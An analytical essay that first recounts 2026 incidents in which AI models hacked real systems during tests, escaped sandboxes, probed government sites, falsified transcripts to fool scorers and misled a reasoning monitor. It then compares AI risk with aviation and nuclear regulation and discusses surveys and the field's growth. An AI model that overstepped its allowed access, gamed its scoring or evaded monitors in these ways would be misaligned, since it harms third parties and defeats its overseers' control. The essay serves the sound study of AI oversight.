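OpenAI admitted responsibility on 21 July, and two days later Anthropic began searching the records of its own cybersecurity tests. Within a day it had found that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations, in incidents dating back to April. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) adds that the two organisations it had managed to contact had not noticed the break-ins.

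All three breaches happened because Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with the company that ran the tests had left the machines online. In one case, a model took credentials and got into a database holding several hundred rows of a real company's data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. In the third, an internal research model broke into a company's application and stopped after identifying the target as real.

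In August, Anthropic found a fourth breach, from January. Its first search had relied on an AI agent and missed some of the records, which staff came across while collecting material for METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case of similar severity. This is good evidence that no other such breach had occurred, though Claude itself reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts an initial filter picked out.

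The April breaches had gone unnoticed for about three months and the January one for about seven. The Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the United States Congress, objected in a letter to Anthropic that nothing in the company's account suggested its own systems would ever have caught them. Anthropic could reply that it searched voluntarily and published what it found. The objection and the reply are both true, but the reply does not address whether Anthropic's systems would have caught the breaches.

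Anthropic also had to correct its explanation. In July it called the breaches closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, and said the models had believed they were in a simulation. It was somewhat encouraged that the research model had decided to stop, because that model was the newest of the three. Researchers later restarted that model from various points in the record, and it continued the attack in most reruns. They also gave Mythos 5 clearer evidence that its targets were real, and it mostly continued until the evidence was unambiguous.

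Anthropic now attributes the breaches partly to recklessness in the models and partly to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue with its task. The company had described milder forms of both faults before, but its pre-release tests had not shown that they were this severe. It had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signs of whether it was simulated or real and had no permitted solution.

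Anthropic has since built such a test. Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in roughly 80% of test runs, while two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in roughly 30%. This is a real improvement if the test predicts how the models behave elsewhere, but Anthropic doubts that it does.

Its monitoring results were also mixed. The safeguards on a released model, Claude Fable 5, would have blocked the three main breaches. But a monitor designed to catch sabotage and recklessness by reading the model's reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because that reasoning led the monitor to treat the systems as simulated. A developer that uses one AI model to check another needs a checker that the first model's reasoning cannot mislead.

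Another Anthropic failure involved a danger the company had already identified and built a safeguard against. From May 2025 to April 2026, filters meant to stop its models from helping people make biological weapons did not run on conversations with contractors. The Next Web reported the lapse in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Like OpenAI's failure to use its monitoring software, this was an ordinary lapse. The company had the right tool but didn't apply it everywhere. Better alignment research would not have prevented either lapse.

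### Later incidents

That summer, Meta said its models had also hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios. The British government's AI Security Institute reported on 4 August that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the testers had deliberately given the model internet access, so a misconfigured machine can't fully explain the model's behaviour.

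In late September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on American government websites during the summer. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that some agents found developer keys for Department of Education data and others reposted public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission elsewhere online. No private information seems to have leaked. Transluce, an AI evaluator, said that agents that appeared to be OpenAI's had also tried and failed to hack an Education Department website. OpenAI had not confirmed this.

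The same month, an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI contained the incident and says that the escape and the start of its response both happened on 20 September.

| Incident | Had the developer named the danger? | Who noticed? | How long did it take? | What did the developer do? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, July 2026 | In part: it expected cheating and isolated its agents | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | Nine days from the start of the attack, and about eight weeks from the first warning | Stopped the tests, quarantined the main model and paused some training |
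| Anthropic's four breaches, from January 2026 | In part: it knew of milder forms of the behaviour | Anthropic, after OpenAI's disclosure | About three months for the April breaches and seven for the January one | Stopped its cybersecurity tests, paused some training and invited METR |
| OpenAI's research model, September 2026 | Yes, after July | OpenAI | The same day | Paused training of its most capable models |

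The last row is the best evidence that developers learn from their failures. OpenAI first needed an outside company to catch its agents, but within about two months it caught one itself on the day it got out. The second case was simpler, though, because it involved one model with limited access rather than hundreds of agents working together. The error that let the model out shows that OpenAI's repairs after July were incomplete.

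### Pauses and restarts

Both leading companies stopped to deal with a safety problem in 2026, at some expense, though sceptics had doubted that companies in a race would ever do so. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI halted many of its research runs, and it says the new security standards caused great cost and delay. It paused reinforcement learning (a stage of training that rewards a model for good results) for two weeks on the models it intended to release. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer and delayed Astra.

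Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. The company also moved 150 product engineers to security work before resuming testing under new rules, according to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*.

OpenAI announced a second pause on 25 September, promising to resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, and expected to have to pause again. At about the same time, the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. People who trust developers expect them to hold a product back in this way when testing reveals a fault.

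The second pause ended on 1 October, after 11 days by OpenAI's count, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, so it must have begun about five days before the public heard of it. OpenAI's 23 October post, *Securing our frontier model training environment*, describes how the company moved training into offline environments during the pause and had teams of its strongest models try to break out of them.

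The models found unknown flaws in software and mistakes in OpenAI's own services that let them escape their sandboxes, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed these and said it had found no route that agents could easily use while hiding from its monitors. It is much better to find such flaws in a deliberate search than in an attack on another company, but a more capable model may find flaws that this search missed.

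On 22 October, the outside groups METR and Redwood Research reported several further weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, found in a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the groups that it had fixed everything that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

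In each of these pauses, the company that had failed also decided when it was safe to continue. The pauses were short, and a company willing to pause for eleven days, about 3% of a year, may still refuse to stop for as long as it takes to solve alignment. But the pauses do make it harder to argue that competition leaves companies no room for caution.

OpenAI also changed its rules for responding to alarms. Staff who receive one of the most serious alerts must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. On 27 June, staff had let the test continue because they saw no need to stop it.

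### Outside investigators

METR's work on the Hugging Face attack was unusual because its investigators spent a total of six days inside OpenAI and read more than a thousand transcripts with the models' full reasoning. METR took no payment, but it accepted roughly $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models.

OpenAI limited the investigation to the period up to 13 July, which left out the break-in to OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, although METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions without a note in the text. The investigators had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

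METR also admits to a conflict of interest that affects anyone in its position. A harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, and METR says this influenced some of its drafting decisions, though it stands by its claims. Air crash investigators have less reason to worry, because an airline cannot refuse to let them in.

METR has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents. According to The Decoder, METR believes a full investigation could take weeks or months and should examine whether particular training runs caused the behaviour and whether the developer's fixes would address the cause. Its agreement with Anthropic goes further than the one with OpenAI did. It runs for eight weeks, can be extended, and lets employees share confidential information with the investigators.

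Outside scrutiny can help even before an investigator reads any records. Anthropic's own search missed the January breach, and the company found it only because it was preparing records for METR. Outside evaluators working permanently within the companies would create the same pressure all year. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed this in September in an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*.

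### Grades and the developers' own doubts

The Future of Life Institute grades developers twice a year in its AI Safety Index. Seven researchers and governance experts judged nine companies for the Summer 2026 edition, using public information and the companies' answers to a survey. Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C, and Meta received a D+. The American company xAI, China's DeepSeek and France's Mistral all failed. In early December, this was still the latest edition listed on the institute's home page.

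No company earned an A in any of the six categories. NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* says the experts called the industry's efforts on existential safety, which concerns plans for controlling AI at or above the human level, "entirely inadequate". The institute organised the 2023 open letter that called for a pause, so readers may suspect it of grading harshly. Mistral complained that the criteria don't suit companies that let users download and modify their models. Several companies also ignored the survey, which can partly account for a low grade.

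The grades may have been too generous, though. The institute published them on 7 July, before any of the breaches became public. Anthropic received the best grade when neither it nor the graders knew that its models had been breaking into other organisations' systems since January. Graders who rely on public documents and surveys can judge a company's policies but can't discover problems the company itself has missed.

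The developers have become less confident too. OpenAI called the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot" and said that current models make loss-of-control incidents possible. Anthropic had rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment "very low", but in August it raised the rating to "low". It says that reliably detecting dangerous behaviour before release is an open research problem. Condon reports that by late September the heads of both companies had called for slower development.

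These admissions deserve some weight because they could hurt the companies' business. They could also help it, since a warning that a product is dangerously powerful advertises its power, and rules that slow everyone down tend to protect whoever is ahead. But specific admissions, such as the missed alarm in June and the faulty first search, are hard to explain as advertising. The developers also say that their methods are not yet adequate, so no one can cite their confidence as a reason to trust them.

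### Two readings of the incidents

People who trust developers can say that the system worked. No one is known to have died, and the companies stopped the agents, repaired the flaws and told the victims. By late October OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. One company's disclosure also led a competitor to search its own records. Shah and LeCun describe a similar process, in which survivable failures lead to better engineering.

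Critics can reply that the people best placed to see the failures repeatedly missed them. OpenAI's staff saw the message board seven weeks before it became central to an attack, and Hugging Face was the first to detect that attack. Anthropic had the evidence in its files for months. If a company's review turns up 100 organisations to notify, the company was not watching closely enough beforehand.

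Each side is right about a different premise of the argument for trusting developers. The incidents support the claim that people can correct mistakes that get through, at least when the damage is limited. They count against the claim that testing before release will catch dangerous faults, since much of the harm happened during the tests, and Anthropic's audits did not reveal how reckless its models could be. The evidence on gradual growth is mixed. Milder versions of the same behaviour came first, as Shah predicted, but the developers now think they should have taken them more seriously.

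### Recoverable failures and superhuman systems

A record of failures without a catastrophe is some evidence that catastrophes are rare. Suppose that 1% of serious AI failures are irreversible under one theory and 10% under another. If ten serious failures occur and people recover from all of them, the probability of that outcome was about 90% (0.99 to the power of 10) under the first theory and about 35% under the second. The outcome was about 2.6 times as likely under the first theory, so someone who had thought the two theories equally likely should now give the first a probability of about 72%.

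But this calculation assumes that the systems could have done irreversible harm. If they were too weak to do any, both theories predict ten recoveries out of ten, so the record isn't evidence for one over the other. Nobody thinks that the agents of July 2026 could have taken permanent control of the world's computers. We can therefore learn a lot from their failures about how companies handle a security breach, but very little about how often a superhuman system's failures would be irreversible.

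The July agents were also easy to investigate once somebody looked. They crashed a service, left tens of thousands of messages that people could read, and often described their plans openly in their reasoning. A more capable system that was trying to avoid discovery would presumably do none of this.

Even so, there were early signs of concealment. METR found that agents had researched ways to falsify or delete their own transcripts, and that about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained small falsifications. The agents were trying to fool the automatic scorer, not human investigators, but investigators read the same transcripts.

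A fall in the number of known incidents, like the fall in Astra's flags, could mean better behaviour or worse detection. Developers could more easily tell which by planting failures and measuring how many their staff and monitors catch. If they caught 95 out of 100, they would know roughly how good they were at finding failures of that kind. They would still have to guess how well they would do against a system that could invent kinds of failure no human had thought to plant.

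## Whether AI risk should be handled like other technological risks

Aircraft manufacturers and nuclear operators also have to guard against failures that nobody has seen yet. Over several decades, their regulators have developed ways to limit the risk of disaster, estimate that risk when few disasters have occurred, and check the estimate independently. AI developers mostly set and check their own limits in their safety frameworks.

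### Limits in aviation and nuclear power

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to certify the design of an airliner before it can carry passengers in the United States. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) grades failures by severity. A failure that only inconveniences passengers has no probability limit. A catastrophic failure, which would kill two or more people and usually destroy the aircraft, should have a probability of about one in a billion per flight hour or less.

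This limit applies to each kind of catastrophic failure, not to the whole aircraft. British regulators derived it for Concorde, starting in the 1960s. They estimated that severe accidents happened about once per million flight hours and that aircraft systems caused roughly a tenth of them, so they wanted Concorde's systems to cause fewer than one per 10 million hours. They then assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided the allowance equally among them, which gave each a limit of one per billion flight hours.

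No manufacturer could confirm such a number with test flights. For 95% confidence it would need about three billion hours without a failure, and a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying 3,000 hours a year each would take 1,000 years to log them. Engineers instead calculate the risk from the design and from the failure rates of its parts. Suppose an aircraft crashes only if two hydraulic systems fail in the same hour, and each fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail in a given hour is one in 10 billion, well within the limit. But if one failure in every 1,000 has a cause that disables both systems, such as contaminated fluid, the chance is about one in 100 million, ten times the limit.

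The FAA therefore asks manufacturers to search for shared causes of failure. It also requires that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, and it doesn't accept a low calculated probability as sufficient proof of safety.

Such rules still need somebody to enforce them. On Boeing's 737 MAX, one faulty sensor could make the flight software push the nose down repeatedly, and two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. Boeing had assumed that pilots would react correctly within seconds, and the FAA had left much of the checking to Boeing employees. Congress changed the law in 2020, and the FAA now stresses in its guidance that manufacturers must document pilots' response times.

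*Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016) describes the 1986 safety goals of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors. Reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to nearby residents' risk of sudden accidental death, and operating the plant should add no more than 0.1% to their risk of fatal cancer. The risk to society should also be comparable to or lower than that of other ways to generate electricity.

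Deaths are hard to predict, so engineers usually calculate the frequency of core damage, meaning harm to the nuclear fuel severe enough to endanger the public if radioactive material escaped. The guideline is one case per 10,000 years of reactor operation. An advisory committee proposed it in 1987, so it was not part of the 1986 policy (NRC 1997). The guideline for a large release of radioactivity before people nearby can get to safety is one per 100,000 years of reactor operation. In its guide to changes in a plant's licence, the NRC calls these figures indicative and reserves the right to use its judgment.

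### Estimating accidents that have rarely happened

Nuclear engineers estimate these frequencies with probabilistic risk assessment, a method for working out what can go wrong, how likely it is and what the consequences would be. They draw diagrams of the sequences of failures that could lead to an accident, estimate the probability of each step, and add up the results for all the sequences.

After the Fukushima accident in 2011, critics complained that these models made accidents look much rarer than history did. Siu and colleagues, writing for the NRC partly to answer this complaint, report that models of American plants gave an average estimate of about one core-damage accident per 20,000 reactor-years. Estimates from the world's accident record ranged from one per 10,000 reactor-years to one per 500. These estimates vary so much because analysts disagree about what to count. The meltdown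 of three reactors at Fukushima could count as one accident or three, and accidents at old experimental reactors may be poor evidence about modern ones.

The American record alone doesn't refute the models. Models from the 1990s implied about one core damage accident per 10,000 reactor-years. At that rate, the chance of at least one in the 3,840 reactor-years of American operation was about 32%, and there was one, at Three Mile Island. But a single accident can't confirm the models either, and most of the studies that stated their uncertainty gave an upper figure about ten or more times the lower one.

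The models have been more useful for finding weaknesses. They showed how dangerous a complete loss of electrical power would be, and in 1988 the NRC responded by requiring plants to withstand one for a set time. A loss of power led to the meltdowns at Fukushima in 2011. The models have also left out dangers. A major American study drafted in 1974 had no detailed model of fires, and engineers developed one only after a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in 1975.

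The NRC admits that nobody can yet calculate how much the quality of a plant's management affects its risk. This gap would matter a great deal for AI, because several of the failures at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 were management failures, such as letting a test continue after an alarm.

### The case for taking AI as seriously

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". Hundreds of researchers and executives signed it, including Hinton, Altman, Hassabis and Amodei. The statement compares the priority of these risks, not their probability, and gives no figures. It is good evidence that concern about extinction had spread well beyond the singularity movement, but it contains no argument for a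 doubter to examine.

Sotala and Yampolskiy argue that AI risk must be worth studying by comparing it with asteroid risk. Many models suggest that an asteroid large enough to threaten civilisation hits the Earth at most once every 500,000 years, though some allow for one every 100,000 years. Even the higher rate means a chance of slightly under 0.1% per century, and scientists generally consider the danger worth studying. Sotala and Yampolskiy think AGI is much more likely than that to arrive within a century, with a reasonable chance that its power would then rise very rapidly.

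This comparison leaves out a step, because the arrival of AGI, unlike an asteroid impact, is not in itself a disaster. Suppose AGI has a 50% chance of arriving this century, and a 20% chance of then gaining power very rapidly. The risk of disaster by this route exceeds the asteroid risk only if this rapid gain in power has more than a 1% chance of ending in disaster. Most people who have considered the question would probably accept that the chance is above 1%, but they need a reason to accept it.

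Studying a risk can reveal that it is smaller than people feared, as happened with asteroids. Astronomers have now found the great majority of near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre wide, and none of them is on course to hit the Earth in the next century, so the estimated risk has fallen. In 2022 NASA also changed the orbit of a small, harmless asteroid by crashing a spacecraft into it.

### What AI researchers estimate

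The largest survey of AI researchers comes from AI Impacts, the research group that interviewed Shah in 2019. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, its lead researcher Katja Grace ran the survey in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences or in leading journals.

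Survey respondents received different versions of the question about extinction. The median answer was a 5% chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, and it was also 5% when the question added "within the next 100 years". DailyAI reports that between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents gave such outcomes at least a 10% chance, depending on the question.

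In a third version, respondents estimated the chance that humans would be unable to control advanced AI and that this would cause the same outcome. The median rose to 10%, though this is only one way AI advances could lead to extinction and so can't be more likely than all of them together. People tend to give round numbers, so a few changed answers can move a median from 5% to 10%. Still, the result suggests that many respondents had no settled estimate.

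The wording of the questions greatly affected the survey's forecasts of AI progress. The combined forecast gave machines an even chance of outperforming humans at every task by 2047, but an even chance of being able to take over every occupation only by 2116. An occupation is largely a collection of tasks, so the 69-year gap is hard to explain except by the wording.

Only about 15% of the invited researchers took part. Grace and colleagues checked for participation bias by comparing how different groups responded, but such a check can't measure the opinions of people who declined. In the most extreme case, where nobody who declined would have given a chance of 10% or more, only about 6% of all the invited researchers would have done so on the least alarming question.

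It is also unclear who counts as an expert. Yampolskiy argues that most AI researchers are not experts on AI safety, just as an expert on cement may know little about where to put emergency exits. He uses this point against sceptics, but it applies equally to AI researchers who are worried. Surveying safety researchers instead would not solve the problem, since many chose the field because they already thought the danger was great.

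The Forecasting Research Institute, an American nonprofit, also surveys superforecasters, people who did extremely well in earlier forecasting contests. In a tournament it held in 2022, the median AI expert put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. The two groups still disagreed by a factor of about eight after discussing their reasons at length. Superforecasters earned their records mostly on questions about the next few months or years, so those records are little evidence of how well they can forecast the rest of the century.

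The groups agree more about smaller disasters. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a Forecasting Research Institute survey from May and June 2026, asked whether AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median expert put the chance at 62% and the median superforecaster at 70%. Many air crashes have killed more than 50 people, and the FAA calls a failure catastrophic if it kills two. Someone who thinks talk of extinction is absurd could still want AI developers to be regulated as aircraft manufacturers are.

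| Risk | Estimate | Main evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid impact that threatens civilisation | Under 0.1% per century | Counts of craters and asteroids | Large impacts are rare, so models disagree |
| Core damage at an American reactor | About once per 20,000 reactor-years | Engineering models, with failure rates from experience | The models can miss causes, and can't measure management |
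| Extinction or similar disaster from AI | Median of 5% or 10% among surveyed researchers | Opinion | No agreed model, and answers vary with wording |

The estimates for AI are therefore much higher than the others but have much weaker support. Siu and colleagues note that early nuclear risk assessments used experts' guesses about how often certain faults would start an accident, and that later records showed the guesses had been too high. AI researchers may also be guessing too high, although the nuclear experts were at least judging equipment that already existed.

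### Whether concern about AI wastes attention

The philosopher Alfred Nordmann objects that ethical concern is a scarce resource, which people should not waste on unlikely futures such as AGI. Daniel Dennett, also a philosopher, called worrying about AGI an "imprudent pastime" because it distracts from more immediate threats. Sotala and Yampolskiy cite both arguments among the reasons people have given for doing nothing.

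Nordmann is right that attention is limited, but this justifies ignoring a risk only if it is very small or nothing useful can be done about it. Sotala and Yampolskiy accept that doing nothing could be reasonable if AGI in the near future seemed extremely unlikely, if it was too early for any precaution to work, or if the precautions cost too much. Nordmann and Dennett wrote before large language models, when it was much easier to argue that the first two conditions held. Few experts would now call AGI within decades extremely unlikely, and researchers can test safety methods on capable systems.

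Expense and harmful side effects are still good reasons to reject some precautions. A research programme costs little compared with what companies spend on AI, while a worldwide halt to AI development could delay medical treatments for millions of people. Nordmann's argument is therefore stronger against a halt than against research. Dennett's concern about distraction is also a weak objection to measures that deal with both kinds of threat. Inspectors who can examine a company's models and incident records could look for discrimination and fraud as well as signs that a system is escaping control.

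Yampolskiy quotes a different objection from Michael Shermer, the founder of *Skeptic* magazine, who says that doomsday scenarios depend on "a long sequence of if-then contingencies", any of which could fail. Reactor accidents also depend on long, unlikely sequences, and engineers judge a reactor's safety by adding up the probabilities of all of them. If 1,000 separate sequences each have a one in 10 million chance per year, the total chance of an accident is about one in 10,000 per year. Shermer's point is a good reason to doubt any single story about how AI will destroy humanity, but not to dismiss the total risk.

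### Probabilities without frequencies

Some critics think it is meaningless to estimate the probability that AI will cause human extinction, because this has never happened and there is no agreed model for calculating the probability. They are right that a 5% survey median is not a measurement. But there has never been an all-out nuclear war between superpowers either, and governments still maintain hotlines and treaties to prevent one. They could justify these measures whether the chance was 1% or 10%.

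We can apply the same test to AI by asking whether a decision would change within the range of reasonable estimates. Outside inspections of frontier developers would be worth their cost at a risk of 5%, and probably also at 0.38%. The case for halting AI development might depend heavily on which figure is right. Using the 5% median to support a halt therefore requires better evidence than using it to support inspections.

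### Tiny chances of vast harm

Another worry is that people could justify anything by multiplying a tiny chance by an enormous harm. Suppose a stranger promises to use magic to save 100 billion billion lives if you give him your wallet. If you think there is a one in a billion chance that he is telling the truth, the expected benefit is 100 billion lives. Yudkowsky described this problem in 2007 and called it Pascal's mugging, so people in the movement have long known about it.

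The usual estimates of AI risk don't depend on this kind of reasoning. A 5% chance that AI kills all of the roughly 8 billion people now alive means 400 million expected deaths, without counting future generations, which would make AI one of the most serious problems in the world by ordinary standards. A one in a billion chance means eight expected deaths, and would deserve little attention unless we also counted enormous numbers of people who might live in the future. The objection is a good reason to be wary of arguments that rely on counting them.

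The limits in other industries lead to a similar result. A 5% risk spread evenly over a century is about 0.05% per year. That is five times the NRC's guideline for core damage at one reactor, and core damage at Three Mile Island caused no known deaths.

A single research grant might reduce the risk of extinction by only one in a million, which would still save 8,000 lives in expectation if the estimate is right. Inspecting one aircraft also has only a tiny chance of preventing a crash, but airlines know how inspections prevent crashes and can check whether they work. Researchers who ask for money to prevent extinction should likewise explain how their project would reduce the risk and what result would show that it had failed, neither of which the stranger with the magic powers can do.

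### Equal scrutiny

We can treat AI like other dangerous technologies without believing that it is as likely to cause a disaster. Regulators examine the design of airliners closely even though any given flight is very unlikely to crash. Bryson claims that AGI would be no more dangerous than other technologies, but governments license the most dangerous of those, so this claim is not a reason to leave AGI unregulated.

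If AI developers faced the same scrutiny as aircraft manufacturers and nuclear operators, they would have to do several things:

- **Accept a limit in advance.** A public body would decide how much risk of each kind of harm is tolerable before the developer had a product to sell.
- **List the possible failures.** The developer would describe how each could happen and how serious it would be, including harm during training and testing.
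- **Survive any single failure.** The developer would have to show, for example, that a model could not cause a catastrophe merely because its alignment training had failed or its sandbox had leaked. When OpenAI's agents escaped their sandboxes in July 2026, no second safeguard kept them from attacking Hugging Face.
- **Look for shared causes.** If copies of one model both did the work and checked it, the developer could not treat them as independent safeguards.
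- **Repeat the analysis after changes.** The FAA expects at least an assessment of how any modification affects an aircraft's safety analysis, and AI companies release new models every few months.
- **Persuade somebody who can refuse.** NRC staff review a plant's whole application and reach their own decision, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic decided for themselves when to resume work after their pauses in 2026.

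No developer could currently give a credible figure for the chance that a superhuman system would turn against people. But in aviation, the FAA uses probabilities only for hazards that engineers can control statistically, and relies on design rules and expert judgment for the rest. An AI regulator could ask for numbers where developers can obtain them, such as the share of deliberately planted failures that their monitors catch. Where such numbers aren't available, the regulator could restrict what a system may do, such as by keeping it away from power grids or weapons. A program that only suggests recipes would need hardly any analysis, just as the FAA sets no probability limit for a faulty reading light.

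Licensing AI would take time, and large companies could handle the process more easily than small ones. It could also delay benefits such as new medicines, and a regulator should count those delays as harm, just as the NRC compares nuclear power with the alternatives in its goals. If only one country licensed AI, the most dangerous work might move elsewhere.

A licence to sell AI models would also come too late to prevent accidents during testing or training, like those of 2026. Nuclear regulation starts earlier. The operator of a new American reactor must have an up-to-date risk assessment before it first loads fuel, long before it sells any electricity. For an AI developer, the equivalent moment would be before it trains a much more capable model, or before it gives that model tools and a connection to other computers.

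## How the dismissals affect research and public debate

A regulator can only demand tests that somebody has already invented, so licensing AI would depend on years of earlier research into its dangers. People who study those dangers often complain that ridicule has held the research back. Their complaint describes a vicious circle:

1. Critics call the subject a religion or science fiction, and it becomes disreputable.
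2. Researchers avoid it to protect their reputations.
3. Funders and publishers lose interest too.
4. Little evidence appears, and critics cite the shortage as proof that they were right.

If this is what happened, we can infer little about the danger from the shortage of evidence, because hardly anyone was looking for any. But the critics may also have dismissed the subject because it had little evidence to begin with, a complaint Bringsjord and his co-authors made in 2012.

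### Academic resistance

Chalmers noticed in 2010 that philosophers, cognitive scientists and AI researchers had mostly ignored the singularity. Good was an eminent academic, but few people appreciated his paper when it appeared. Later discussion took place mainly on internet forums, in popular books and at workshops organised by the Singularity Institute. Chalmers called this resistance a shame and suggested that it was "perhaps" due to the idea's "highly speculative flavor".

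One philosopher guesses that academics have written little about the singularity because the idea is speculative, not because people have insulted it. Some academics might avoid a subject because they would rather spend their time on ideas they know how to test, and others because their colleagues would laugh. We can't tell from the lack of papers which reason was more common.

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the main professional society in the field, examined the subject in 2008 and 2009. Its president, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, set up a panel on the long-term future of AI. Yampolskiy quotes the panel as sceptical about an intelligence explosion, a "coming singularity" and any large-scale loss of control over intelligent systems. The panel attributed the more radical views to "futurists and science-fiction authors".

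Yet the panel also favoured more research on how to understand and verify the behaviour of complex computer systems, to reduce surprises. Some members wanted researchers to define an intelligence explosion more precisely. The panel is therefore a poor example of a profession refusing to consider extreme scenarios, because its members considered them, doubted them and asked for work that would have been useful whether or not those doubts were right. Their doubts may still have discouraged younger researchers from entering the field, but the panel's report doesn't show whether they did.

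Ridicule was common. Yampolskiy lists more than thirty dismissive descriptions of AI risk and the people who study it, including "crypto-religious", "technopanic", "AI weenies" and "nerd Apocalypse". Critics called safety researchers "alchemists", a comparison Yudkowsky and Soares later made about AI laboratories. Only a few of the terms refer to religion, so even if ridicule kept researchers away from the field, it would be hard to say how much the religion charge contributed.

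Funders could separate these causes by sending reviewers the same research proposal under two descriptions, one mentioning the singularity and the other unexpected behaviour in advanced AI systems, and comparing the scores. Chalmers and Yampolskiy describe how academics behaved but do not offer such a test.

### Funding and the growth of the field

Yampolskiy says that after a paper discussed how someone could build a malevolent AI on purpose, senior researchers contacted the people who wrote it. The researchers were worried about how such publications might affect the development and funding of AI research.

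The story is evidence of pressure, but not quite the kind that the vicious circle depends on. These researchers feared that people would take the subject seriously and that AI research in general would lose funding, not that the subject was too silly to publish on. Yampolskiy doesn't report that anyone withdrew a paper or lost a grant as a result.

Research on AI safety has grown very quickly despite any pressure from the dismissals. Silva and Oduro counted 34 safety papers at ten leading conferences in 2020 and 1,282 in 2025. The field's share rose most sharply between 2023 and 2024, when the number of safety papers went from 160 to 580. About 97% of the safety papers appeared at mainstream conferences on machine learning and language processing, so the field's main venues did accept such work.

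Dismissals were also frequent and prominent in those years. In June 2023 a *Nature* editorial urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday and quoted critics who said that claims about extinction "sound closer to a religion than research". The field still grew. ChatGPT, a capable product that anyone could try, had appeared the previous November and probably attracted more researchers than the dismissals drove away.

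But rapid growth doesn't show that stigma had no effect, because stigma that kept out a constant share of papers would shrink the field without changing its growth rate. For example, if stigma had kept out half of all potential safety papers in both 2020 and 2025, then without it there would have been 68 papers in 2020 and 2,564 in 2025, still about a 38-fold increase. Silva and Oduro also counted papers, not grants, so their figures can't show whether funders hesitated.

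The growth was also uneven. Nearly three-quarters of the safety papers were about understanding what happens inside models, attacking models to find their weaknesses, or training them to behave well. Only 28 of the 2,182 papers were mainly about controlling untrustworthy models, scheming and deception, tests for dangerous capabilities, or biological risks. These topics are the closest to what the movement has warned about, and someone who believes in the vicious circle might say that researchers still avoid them.

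The low number could have less sinister explanations. Much work on dangerous capabilities comes from companies and government institutes, which often publish it themselves. Each paper was also counted under only one main topic, so a paper on finding signs of deception inside a model could have been counted as interpretability. The low number is a reason to ask researchers why they chose their topics, but we can't infer their reasons from it.

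Academic resistance may also have made the religion charge seem more plausible. When universities showed little interest, the movement relied on its own forums, institutes and donors. This meant that outside funders couldn't stop the research. But a group with its own meeting places, vocabulary and patrons looks more like a sect than a group of university professors does, even if both study the same question.

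### What AI experts know about the arguments

Researchers who avoid a subject may not know its main arguments. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts about their familiarity with safety concepts and their reactions to common arguments. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.) The experts fell into two groups. One saw AI as a tool that people can control, and the other saw it as an agent that people may be unable to control.

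Of the 111 respondents, 78% agreed or strongly agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, so most did not dismiss the danger. If the sample were random, the margin of error would be about eight percentage points, and even the low end would be a large majority. But people who agree to answer a survey about AI safety may be more interested in it than their colleagues, which would make the figure too high.

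Many respondents were unfamiliar with the basic ideas. Only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the standard name for Bostrom and Omohundro's argument about resources and shutdown. The least concerned respondents were the least familiar with such concepts. Field suggests that people communicating about AI safety should begin by explaining these concepts.

This advice assumes that learning the concepts would make experts more concerned, but the correlation has several possible explanations:

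- Ignorance reduces concern, because people who don't know the arguments have less reason to worry.
- Lack of concern leads to ignorance, because few people study a danger they don't believe in.
- A third factor affects both. For example, someone whose friends work on AI safety may pick up both the vocabulary and the worry from them.

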